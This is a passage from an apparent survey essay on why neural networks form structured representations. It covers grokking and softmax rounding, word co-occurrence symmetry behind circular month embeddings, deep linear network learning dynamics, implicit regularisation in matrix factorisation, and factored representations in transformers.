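If the frequency patterns of modular addition also appear without weight decay, then weight decay cannot be their only cause. This was hard to check for years because networks trained on small datasets without a regulariser usually memorised the training pairs and never generalised. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced many of those failures to rounding errors.

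Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its predictions. The gradient eventually points mostly in that direction. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, then adds the exponential of a very large logit to the much smaller exponentials of the others. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) calculates that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic loses the smaller terms when the correct logit leads the others combined by about 16.6. The computer then rounds both the loss and the gradient on the correct logit to zero, and useful learning stops.

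Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With the usual softmax, its test accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the softmax's exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive logits, the network generalised. The total size of its weights rose substantially as it did, so grokking does not require shrinking weights. Its output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those of networks trained with decay. Prieto and colleagues call this comparison "very superficial", and it covers only one layer of the network.

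Changing the softmax also changes the loss, which might introduce a new pressure. Barron and colleagues avoided this by keeping cross-entropy and correcting only the arithmetic. They trained a two-layer network without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. The standard and corrected versions improved similarly up to 61% test accuracy, after which the standard version fell to 23% and the corrected one rose to 85%. With weight decay of 0.2, the corrected version reached 100%, but those runs also used a different optimiser setting, so decay may not account for the whole difference. They measured accuracy and logits but did not compare the hidden representations.

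These experiments show that weight decay is unnecessary for grokking, and probably for the frequency structure too. They also weaken one reading of Wang and colleagues' results, since a network that fails without decay may have stalled because of rounding. But a pressure can be sufficient without being necessary, as in the model with two weights. Testing whether weight decay has an effect when it is present requires varying its strength while holding everything else fixed.

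Prieto and colleagues also did this, in an ordinary network with standard softmax. Stronger decay shortened the delay before generalisation, but a setting of 8 prevented the network from generalising fully. They think decay helps mainly by preventing rounding errors and the useless growth of logits. On that view, weight decay lets training continue, but something else causes the preference for a structured solution.

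That explanation cannot apply to networks trained with squared error, which need no softmax. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained 7,560 such networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. Within 24,000 updates, networks with weak decay only memorised, those in a middle band generalised late, and those with strong decay failed. In the middle band, the delay before generalising was inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay.

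Pracher and colleagues attribute this to the error that weight decay leaves. Decay keeps the outputs from fitting the targets perfectly, especially in directions where the network's current features are weak. For a network with one hidden layer, the unfitted fraction of the target in a given direction is 2λ/(Λ + 2λ), where λ is the suitably scaled decay and Λ measures how strongly small changes to the weights move the output in that direction. With λ = 0.01, about 2% of the target remains unfitted when Λ = 1, and 50% when Λ = 0.02. This error continues to produce a gradient after the network has memorised its training set, and under the theory's assumptions the gradient strengthens the weak features that the task needs.

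In a separate network trained on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues saw periodic structure sharpen between updates 3,000 and 20,000, much of it after training accuracy had levelled off. The timing of generalisation is weaker evidence for their mechanism because, as they point out, linear models with fixed features can show the same dependence on learning rate and weight decay. Some of the networks that only memorised might also have generalised with more updates. But changing the weight decay alone moved networks from memorising to generalising within the same number of updates, and softmax rounding error does not explain the change.

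## The case for structure in the data

In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, the twelve month vectors formed a circle because the correlations between months in the text already had a circular structure. If this is typical, most of the order in a representation comes from the training data, and weight decay, narrow layers and gradient descent only affect how much of that order the representation keeps. Karkada and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They use counts of which words appear near each other to derive the shapes that representations of months, years and places should form, and compare these shapes with the representations in trained models.

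### From word counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues took their counts from English Wikipedia, keeping the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted how often each pair of words appeared within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P_ij be the resulting probability of the pair i and j, and P_i the overall probability of word i. If words fell independently of one another, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The *normalised co-occurrence* measures the departure from independence:

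M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

It is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never occur together.

Word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, learns word vectors by pulling together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushing unrelated ones apart. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler one that closely matches it while the vectors are small. Training and final performance remained very similar. To a good approximation, the method adjusts the vectors until the inner product of those for words i and j is as close as possible to M_ij, in squared error.

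The best-fitting embeddings with d dimensions use the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each dimension corresponds to one eigenvector, scaled to length one, and a word's coordinate in that dimension is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

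Suppose there were only two words, and M had rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the rule puts the words at about (1.22, 0.71) and (1.22, −0.71). The inner product of each word with itself is 2, and the inner product of the two words is 1, which matches M. With a single dimension, both words would be at 1.22 and could not be told apart.

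### Why the months form a circle

January and February occur together about as often as November and December. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, a pattern Karkada and colleagues call *translation symmetry*. The calendar wraps around, so December and January are also one month apart. Each row in the months' part of M is therefore the row above it shifted by one place.

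Any table of this kind has waves as its eigenvectors. If each month has the value of a cosine that completes one cycle per year, multiplying the list of values by M gives each month a weighted sum of all twelve, with equal weights on the months r steps before and r steps after. Because cos(θ − φ) + cos(θ + φ) = 2 cos φ cos θ, each of these pairs contributes a fixed multiple of the month's own value. The whole sum is therefore also a fixed multiple of that value, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The same holds for a sine, with the same multiple, and for waves that complete two or more cycles per year.

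Because the sine and cosine share an eigenvalue, they have the same amplitude. Together they place the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart.

The amplitudes depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with the interval. On Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially, except that a month's co-occurrence with itself does not fit the curve. Karkada and colleagues let the year run from −1 to 1 and write σ for the distance over which the exponential falls by a factor of about 2.7. For a wave with n cycles per year, the squared amplitude is then

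a_n² = 2σ / (1 + π²σ²n²)

when the points on the calendar are many and closely spaced. They also derive a version for a finite number of points. Taking σ = 0.5, which corresponds to three months, the two formulas give:

| Cycles per year | Squared amplitude, many points | Squared amplitude, twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

With these values, the once-a-year circle accounts for about 56% of the variance among the twelve month vectors, so a two-dimensional plot of them shows mostly that circle. A third dimension adds a wave with two cycles, which raises the circle at two opposite points and lowers it at the two points halfway between them. The result is the saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringle.

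Historical years do not wrap around. Their eigenvectors are still essentially sines and cosines, but the open ends mean the frequencies are no longer whole numbers. With σ = 0.5 again, the first two waves complete about 0.73 and 1.11 cycles between the earliest year and the latest. The first wave mostly separates early years from late ones, and the second separates both ends from the middle, so the years lie along an open loop. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples to the loop.

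A linear readout can recover a date from a model's activations because it can add up these same waves to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a one-dimensional concept such as time, the squared error of the best readout shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components, up to a constant.

### How well the predicted shapes match

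Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the co-occurrence counts and compared the predicted curves with embeddings from Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a language model. The months formed a circle and the years a rippled open curve in both the embeddings and the activations. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest components varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. The same was true in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole texts into vectors.

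The Wikipedia embeddings are weaker evidence than they look because Karkada and colleagues computed them by decomposing M directly, not by running gradient descent. Comparing these embeddings with the predictions therefore tests whether the symmetry holds in real text, but not whether training follows the rule. The comparison with Gemma is more informative because Gemma was trained without a co-occurrence table.

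The mismatches are also informative. The years of the two world wars put kinks in the curve because Wikipedia covers them much more heavily than other years. "May" sits off the circle because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves back towards the circle when the prompt makes clear that it is a month, an effect of context that counts of word pairs cannot explain. Gemma also splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations, and its strongest component for the states distinguishes names with two tokens, such as New York. Both of these patterns come from how the model splits text into tokens.

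*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measured the match for the months on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. Replacing each month pair's co-occurrence with the average for its interval preserved 87% of the variation. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

Storan and colleagues also extend the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, the co-occurrence of major and minor chords stays roughly the same when every chord is transposed or when musical inversion swaps major and minor. The theory therefore predicts two interleaved circles, one for each kind of chord, and these matched the chord embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other celestial objects, it predicts spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on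 a sphere, which Storan and colleagues found in five of seven language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same normalised table to hierarchies of concepts.

It is less clear why pairwise counts should matter so much in a transformer, which uses far more than pairs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a partial answer. Attention lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, and its average effect over a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence.

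Even a close match covers only the positions of the words, not the curve drawn through them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B behaves like seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's later activations changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The data may well put the seven days in order around a circle without the model treating the circle as a continuous scale.

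### Erasing the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on the months' co-occurrences with one another by erasing those co-occurrences. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in practice they set M_ij to zero in the table for every pair of months, which left each month's co-occurrences with all other words intact. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the values that had been erased.

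The information about the months' order came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often with "August". Karkada and colleagues repeated the test with a table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased, and still recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. The reconstruction error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

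The rest of the table predicts the missing entries, which is a very direct form of statistical redundancy. To explain why the embeddings exploit it, Karkada and colleagues model each seasonal word as having a peak time of year and occurring more often near that time. The co-occurrence of two such words then depends only on the gap between their peaks, so the yearly waves extend over all the seasonal words, and the waves' eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of those words. No entry of M is larger than 2 in absolute value, so erasing a 12 by 12 block cannot shift any eigenvalue by more than 24, however many seasonal words there are. With enough seasonal words, the erasure therefore hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

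Filling in the missing circle requires a limited number of embedding dimensions as well as redundancy in the data. In the idealised case where M has no negative eigenvalues, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the whole table, including the zeros that Karkada and colleagues had written into it. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions cannot fit every entry, so they keep the strong patterns that many words share.

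### Symmetry under cross-entropy

Language models learn by predicting a distribution over the next token with cross-entropy, not by fitting a table of word pairs. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) proves that symmetries in the data carry over to the learned vectors in this setting too, although in a much simplified model. This *layer-peeled* model keeps only the last step of a language model, where the logits are the inner products of context vectors and the output vectors of candidate tokens. The optimiser can choose the context vectors freely, whereas a full language model computes them from text.

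Suppose the text "A project starts on Monday and finishes on" continues with Tuesday half the time, Wednesday 30% of the time and Thursday 20%. If changing the starting day only shifts these probabilities along the week, the targets have the same kind of symmetry as the months. Du and colleagues show that the best output vectors and context vectors then have this symmetry too, so within each set, the similarity of the vectors for two days depends only on the interval between the days.

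The proof turns a difficult problem in two sets of vectors into an easier one in their product, the logit matrix. As with weight decay on two factors, limits on the total squared size of the two sets amount to a limit on the nuclear norm of the logits. Adding a constant to all of a context's logits doesn't change the probabilities, so Du and colleagues require each context's logits to sum to zero. The problem then has exactly one solution. Shifting every day by one leaves the targets as a whole unchanged, so it turns the best logits into equally good ones. Because the solution is unique, the shift must leave it unchanged too. The logits determine the inner products within each set of vectors, so these have the same symmetry.

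The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The optimiser can choose the context vectors without regard to what a real network could compute.
- Both size limits bind at the optimum. They stand in for weight decay.
- There are at least as many hidden dimensions as candidate tokens. This is easy to satisfy for seven weekdays but fails for a full vocabulary.
- The symmetry is exact, whereas in real text it is only approximate.

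Du and colleagues compared the predictions with open-weight language models and found approximately the expected patterns for weekdays and for interchangeable words such as "fork", "knife" and "plate", whose output vectors should all be equally far apart. The fit varied between models, and GPT-2 XL departed noticeably from the prediction on a colour-mixing test.

But symmetry alone does not produce a circle. Suppose Monday is always followed by Tuesday, Tuesday by Wednesday, and so on. Each day is then the answer, with certainty, in exactly one context. Shuffling the days, and the contexts to match, leaves the data unchanged, so the seven output vectors form a simplex. The simplex does not reflect the order of the week, even though the data specify that order perfectly.

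The graded probabilities in the project example contain a preference for the circle. The wave with one cycle per week has a strength of 0.77, compared with 0.33 and 0.36 for the waves with two and three. If the limit on the vectors is very tight, the best logits use almost only the strongest wave, and the days form a circle. With a looser limit, they also use the other waves. The shape therefore depends on both the data and the size of the weights, and Du and colleagues' theorem relies on an explicit pressure, though that pressure is not specific to weekdays.

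### From a table to vectors

The statistics explain which waves appear, why slow ones dominate and why the circle remains after its most obvious source is removed. But they determine only the table M. The vectors also depend on the rule that turns M into coordinates, and that rule depends on the loss, the width and the training procedure.

The loss determines which table the vectors fit and how much each error counts. With unlimited width, word2vec's own loss would reproduce the pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j). This is close to M when the ratio is moderate, but for a pair that never occurs together, it goes to minus infinity while M equals −2. Karkada and colleagues note that fitting this logarithm by least squares gives embeddings that perform poorly, so the choice of table affects performance. The weighting of errors also affects the order in which a model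 learns the components of the data. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified next-token model and shows that a suitable reweighting of the squared loss makes it learn all the components at once. Karkada, Simon and colleagues found that the ordinary word2vec approximation learns them one at a time. Two runs on the same data with different weightings could therefore learn different components if both stopped early.

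Width sets how many components survive. In the autoencoders trained on word counts, the month vectors lost their circle as the hidden layer widened, even though the text stayed the same. This result doesn't contradict the theorem about M, because those networks had a ReLU and a different loss, but it does contradict the stronger claim that the statistics fix the geometry regardless of the network.

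The rule also depends on whether the model has one table of vectors or two. With one table (tied embeddings), the inner products between words determine the vectors up to a rotation, but they cannot reproduce the negative eigenvalues of M, which make up about half of the total on Wikipedia. Two tables (untied embeddings) can reproduce them, because the loss involves only products between a vector in one table and a vector in the other. However, these products determine the vectors only up to an invertible matrix Q, as in the two-layer linear network.

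Suppose the cosine and sine of the months' circle both have eigenvalue 4. The balanced solution gives each of them a factor of 2 in both tables, and the months form a circle in each. Another solution gives the cosine a factor of 4 in the first table and 1 in the second, and the sine a factor of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The products are still 4, so the fit is equally good, but the months in each table lie on an ellipse four times as long as it is wide. More extreme factors would flatten it almost to a line. The data require both waves to be present but do not determine their relative size in either table.

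Karkada and colleagues obtain the circle by choosing how training starts. For two tables W and W′, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference WᵀW − W′ᵀW′ constant. They start W′ as a rotated copy of W, so the difference is zero throughout training. The two tables must therefore share each eigenvalue equally, which makes the waves from the text form a circle. Weight decay would favour the same split, but their derivation does not need it.

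## The case for training dynamics

In Karkada and colleagues' work, the representations of the months form a circle, rather than an ellipse that would fit the data equally well, because of how training starts. The starting weights and the steps of gradient descent can also affect which patterns a network learns first and, when more than one solution fits the data, which one it reaches.

### One mode at a time

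The two-layer linear network W₂W₁x is simple enough to show how this happens. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves its training equations for squared error, assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The singular value decomposition of the input-target correlation matrix then splits the task into *modes*. Each mode links one input direction to one output direction with a strength equal to its singular value σ. The network has learned a mode when W₂W₁ has strength σ along it.

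Let a be the mode's strength in the first layer and b its strength in the second, so that the network's overall strength is s = ab. If the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes do not interfere, and each has its own loss of ½(σ − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

da/dt = b(σ − ab) and db/dt = a(σ − ab)

By the product rule, s changes at the rate (a² + b²)(σ − s). If the layers start balanced, with a = b, they stay balanced, and a² + b² equals 2s. Therefore

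ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

The factor σ − s is the remaining error. The factor 2s comes from having two layers. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's strength, so a mode that is nearly absent from both barely grows at first. Starting from s₀, the solution is

s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1)e^(−2σt))

The table compares two modes, with σ = 4 and σ = 1, that both start at 0.001. In a single-layer network, the rule is just ds/dt = σ − s.

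| Time | Two layers, σ = 4 | Two layers, σ = 1 | One layer, σ = 4 | One layer, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 3.46 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 3.97 | 0.99 |

At time 2, the two-layer network has learned the strong mode but only about 5% of the weak one, while the single-layer network has learned 86% of each. Both networks can compute the same functions and minimize the same loss function, so the difference in learning comes from splitting the function across two layers. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) recommends deep linear networks as models because they show how depth affects learning without changing what the network can express.

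Smaller starting weights widen the gap between the times at which the two modes are learned. A mode reaches half its final strength at time ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ). When both modes start at a thousandth, this is 1.04 for the strong mode and 3.45 for the weak one. When both start at a millionth, the times are 1.90 and 6.91.

Real networks do not start with their weights lined up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that linear networks starting from small random weights still followed the formula closely. So did a nonlinear network trained on the same hierarchical data, although they expected that match to depend on the problem.

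*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used these equations to explain why networks learn broad categories before narrow ones. It considered networks that learn the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying. The mode that separates animals from plants then has a singular value of √3, or about 1.73, while the modes that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose have a singular value of 1. The network learns to separate animals from plants first because that mode has the larger singular value.

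Partway through training, the network makes a systematic mistake. When it has learned only what all four items share and how animals differ from plants, its output for "can fly" is 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon. The salmon's value falls back to zero only when the network learns to tell the two animals apart. The hidden layer goes through the same stages because an item's coordinate along each mode is proportional to √s, so the items first form two groups, animals and plants, which later split.

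### What remains at the end of training

With complete data, enough hidden neurons and squared error, this ordering is temporary. Both modes in the table eventually reach full strength, whereas weight decay of 1.5 permanently removed the weaker one. If training stopped at time 2, the weaker mode would be about a ninth as strong as the other in the hidden layer, compared with half as strong at the end of training.

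However, the starting weights can permanently affect the representation. As with the two tables of word vectors, the difference a² − b² stays constant during training. If the strong mode starts with a = 3 and b = 0.1, it ends at about a = 3.24 and b = 1.23, rather than a = b = 2. The product is 4 in both cases, but the hidden activations along this mode are 62% larger in the first.

Saxe and colleagues demonstrated this in whole networks. Two networks that started from different small random weights ended with different individual neurons but nearly identical similarity matrices. Two that started from large random weights learned the same function but had different similarity matrices. So gradient descent can pick out one geometry from the many that Braun and colleagues showed to be possible, but only when it starts from small weights.

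### Missing entries

Gradient descent can also have a lasting effect on the function a network learns, if the data do not determine that function. Suppose a network must learn a two-by-two table. The top row is 4 and 2, the bottom left entry is 2, and the bottom right entry is missing. A single matrix trained from zero leaves the missing entry at 0, because no training example produces a gradient for it.

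With two factors, training also changes the missing entry, because that entry is the product of the second row of one factor and the second column of the other. Fitting the bottom left entry trains that row, and fitting the top right entry trains that column. If the weights start tiny and balanced, the missing entry ends near 1, so the bottom row is about half the top row and the table is nearly rank one. This happens because the product first grows along a single direction, which is enough to fit all three known entries. Once they are fit, no error remains to make a second direction grow.

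Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied larger problems of this kind. They generated 50 by 50 symmetric matrices, including one of rank 2, and gave gradient descent 300 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. They wrote the matrix as UUᵀ, with U also 50 by 50 so the rank was not limited, used no regulariser and trained to convergence. Starting near zero with small steps, gradient descent still recovered the original matrix well. With only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix, it also tended to find fits with a low nuclear norm.

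Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the starting weights and the steps shrink towards zero, gradient descent ends at the fit with the lowest nuclear norm. Weight decay on two factors penalises the same norm, so if the conjecture holds, gradient descent implicitly exerts the pressure that weight decay exerts explicitly. They proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter.

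In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that training does not always lead to the fit with the lowest nuclear norm. They trained products of two, three and four matrices to complete 100 by 100 tables of rank 5 or 10. All the products came close to that fit when many entries were known, but when few were known they ended at fits with a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank, a measure that counts directions by how much they contribute. The deeper products tended more strongly towards low rank and filled in the missing entries much better.

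Their analysis of the dynamics explains the effect of depth. With N layers, a singular value grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. The power is 0 for one layer, 1 for two, 4/3 for three and 3/2 for four. If one singular value is 100 times as large as another and the loss gradient is equally strong along both, the larger grows 100 times as fast with two layers, about 464 times as fast with three and 1,000 times as fast with four.

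*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) then gave counterexamples to the conjecture. It showed that, under some assumptions, gradient descent on two factors from vanishingly small weights is equivalent to a greedy procedure that fits the data as well as it can at one rank before moving to the next. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) proves that in some completion problems every norm grows towards infinity while the rank falls towards its minimum, so no penalty on a norm could describe the result.

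This preference depends on the optimiser. *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing* (2018) notes that even in linear regression, AdaGrad and Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, can reach a different solution from plain gradient descent. The preference also helps only with suitable data, such as a low-rank table, whose known entries predict the missing ones. Arora and colleagues remark that implicit regularisation in deep learning seems to occur with some kinds of data but not with random data.

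### Margins that keep growing

Once a linear classifier gets every example right, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the cross-entropy, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that, without any regulariser, this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Zhao compares this with the smallest-norm fit in linear regression, since each is one particular solution among infinitely many with no training errors.

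Take two positive examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), and a boundary that must pass through the origin. The classifier's scores are w₁ and 2w₂, and any positive weights get both examples right. For weights of a given length, the smaller score is largest when the two are equal, so the maximum-margin direction has w₁/w₂ = 2. Gradient descent from zero starts out in the direction (1, 2), where the ratio is only 0.5. The first example therefore has the lower score. Under cross-entropy a low score produces an exponentially larger gradient, so the first score slowly catches up:

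| Time | Loss | w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 1.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000013 | 1.82 |

Between the last two rows, the loss falls a thousandfold, but the ratio covers less than half of its remaining distance to 2. Soudry and colleagues proved that convergence is generally this slow, and suggest that this helps explain why further training can help long after the training error reaches zero. Their theorem also covers problems with several classes and, under restrictive conditions, a single trained layer inside a deep network. *Position* (2026) describes a later extension to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. In the experiments it cites, margins kept growing in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR.

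The order in which modes are learned matters less as training continues, but the pull towards a large margin has most of its effect late. This pull can also undo an unbalanced start. In a two-layer linear classifier, a² − b² stays constant under cross-entropy too, but a and b keep growing, so their ratio approaches 1. If they start at 3 and 0.1, the ratio is about 2.6 when their product reaches 4 and 1.05 when it reaches 100. Under squared error, the product would stop at its target and the imbalance would remain. In practice, the rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues identified can halt this growth early.

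### Equal accuracy, unequal representation

The linear results are for simple models, and most of them describe the function the network learns. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) directly examined the hidden layers of nonlinear networks. They trained networks to report several properties of each input through separate outputs. The properties were statistically independent and the task required all of them equally, so the objective didn't favour any of them.

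In the basic experiment, a network with four hidden layers received a list of zeros and ones. One output had to give the value of a particular input, and another had to indicate whether an odd number of four other inputs were ones. The network learned the easy property almost at once and the hard one much later, but by the end of training it computed both perfectly on new lists. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each property accounted for.

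The easy property accounted for far more of the variance. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the inputs formed two clusters according to the easy property, and the hard one was not visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two directions, the network's output for the easy property was still always correct, but its output for the hard one was no better than chance until they kept at least four directions. To check that the network used what they had measured, they shifted the activations along the easy property's direction. This flipped the output for that property on every input and left the other output unchanged. The hard property's direction worked the same way, except when the shifts were very large.

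Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, although the easy property still dominated. The rest comes from how a network can compute a hard property. It might represent the sixteen possible patterns of the four inputs in many ways while devoting little variance to the final odd-or-even answer. The researchers therefore counted all the variance that those patterns explained. On this measure, a large gap remained when both properties were trained simultaneously, but it vanished when the hard property was trained first, and in some cases it reversed slightly.

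This is good evidence that the path training takes affects the representation a network learns. The networks had the same final task, data and architecture, and they behaved alike, but training them in a different order produced different representations. The comparison requires changing the objective partway through training, so it doesn't show how large this effect is in an ordinary run.

The linear theory predicts the delay. Lampinen and colleagues also found a larger bias with smaller starting weights, as one would expect if small weights separate the stages of learning. But the theory doesn't predict the lasting difference, since two equally strong modes end up equally strong in a linear network's hidden layer under squared error. Cross-entropy might explain the difference, because the scores for the easy property have longer to grow. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the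 easy property's variance rose most sharply while the network was learning the hard property, long after it had mastered the easy one.

Several variations make the bias look less like a universal law:

- Rare properties, present in 10% of the inputs, explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Some of this is arithmetic, since equal shifts in activation would give the rare property only 36% as much variance.
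- All seven optimisers gave similar gaps without dropout. With moderate dropout, SGD and AdaGrad kept the bias towards the easy property, while Adam and several others ended with a bias towards the hard one.
- In transformers that reported properties one after another, the ones that came earlier in the output were generally represented more strongly near the output.
- Convolutional networks trained on images of single objects represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, represented shape most strongly, even though they too learned colour first.

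The ResNet result shows that the features a network learns first do not always account for the most variance in its representations. Changing the architecture can reverse the order, and so can changing the task, since ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape when each image contained three objects.

### Five hidden processes

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network represents separate causes separately when nothing in the tokens distinguishes them. The training sequences came from five independent hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer saw only arbitrary token numbers and learned to predict the next one.

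To predict well, the network must track what the tokens so far reveal about each process's state. Suppose there are two processes with two states each, and the probability of being in the first state is 0.9 for one process and 0.8 for the other. A *factored* representation stores those two numbers. A *joint* representation stores the probabilities of all four combinations, which are 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. These always add up to one, so they vary in three dimensions. As long as the processes are independent given the tokens, the two representations contain the same information.

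The difference is much larger with five processes. Each has a three-dimensional state, and normalisation leaves two of those dimensions free, so the factored form needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions and the joint form needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The main network had four layers and was 120 dimensions wide. Shai and colleagues trained it with Adam and cross-entropy, without weight decay.

Before training, 95% of the variance in the network's activations spanned about 100 dimensions. That number fell below ten early in training and then settled at 11, whereas a joint representation would have needed about 135. The network represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular parts of the space, so their separate dimension counts added up to 14, close to the 12 they used together. The token embeddings already showed this separation. About 12 directions carried nearly all of their structure, and different directions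 sorted the tokens by the hidden symbols of different processes.

A width of 120 is an explicit pressure, since a joint representation of 242 dimensions could not fit. To address this, Shai and colleagues trained networks up to 480 dimensions wide, and these also settled into the factored form. They got the same result when they linked the processes in a chain, with each one's behaviour depending on the symbols emitted by those before it. Although these processes influence one another, the tokens contain enough information to track each separately.

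In another experiment, Shai and colleagues made the factored form inaccurate by randomly replacing tokens, each with probability ε. A genuine token is informative about all five processes, but a random replacement carries no information about any of them. Because the network cannot distinguish the two, its best beliefs about the processes become correlated. For example, if two processes are equally likely to be both in their first state or both in their second, the separate probabilities are all 0.5 and omit the fact that the two states always match.

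Shai and colleagues tried values of ε up to 0.5. In every run, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of steps. With ε at 0.05 or below, they stayed near ten. With more noise, they gradually spread into more dimensions as the network improved its predictions, but the final spread of variance still looked more like the factored form than the joint one.

Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, gave weaker results. A simple recurrent network 32 dimensions wide matched the transformers, with ten dimensions holding about 95% of the variance. At a width of 64, it needed about 16 dimensions to hold the same share, although it was too narrow to hold the full joint form. At a width of 256, it could have held the joint form but still came much closer to the factored one. An LSTM spread its variance more widely even at a width of 32. Shai and colleagues could recover the states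 of all five processes from every model they tested. They leave open whether the differences between architectures come from the training dynamics.

### Preference or order of learning

The order in which a network learns could explain the results of the noisy runs, which Shai and colleagues interpret as evidence of a preference for the factored form even when it hurts prediction. In the linear network with modes of strength 4 and 1, the strong mode accounts for about 94% of the initial loss. At time 2 the network uses practically one dimension, and later it uses two. The loss does not reward using one dimension, and the network has simply not learned the weak mode yet. With noisy tokens, the separate states of the five processes probably account for most of the possible improvement in prediction, and the correlations between them account for the rest. A network that first learned whatever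 improved prediction most would then learn the factored form before a more accurate one.

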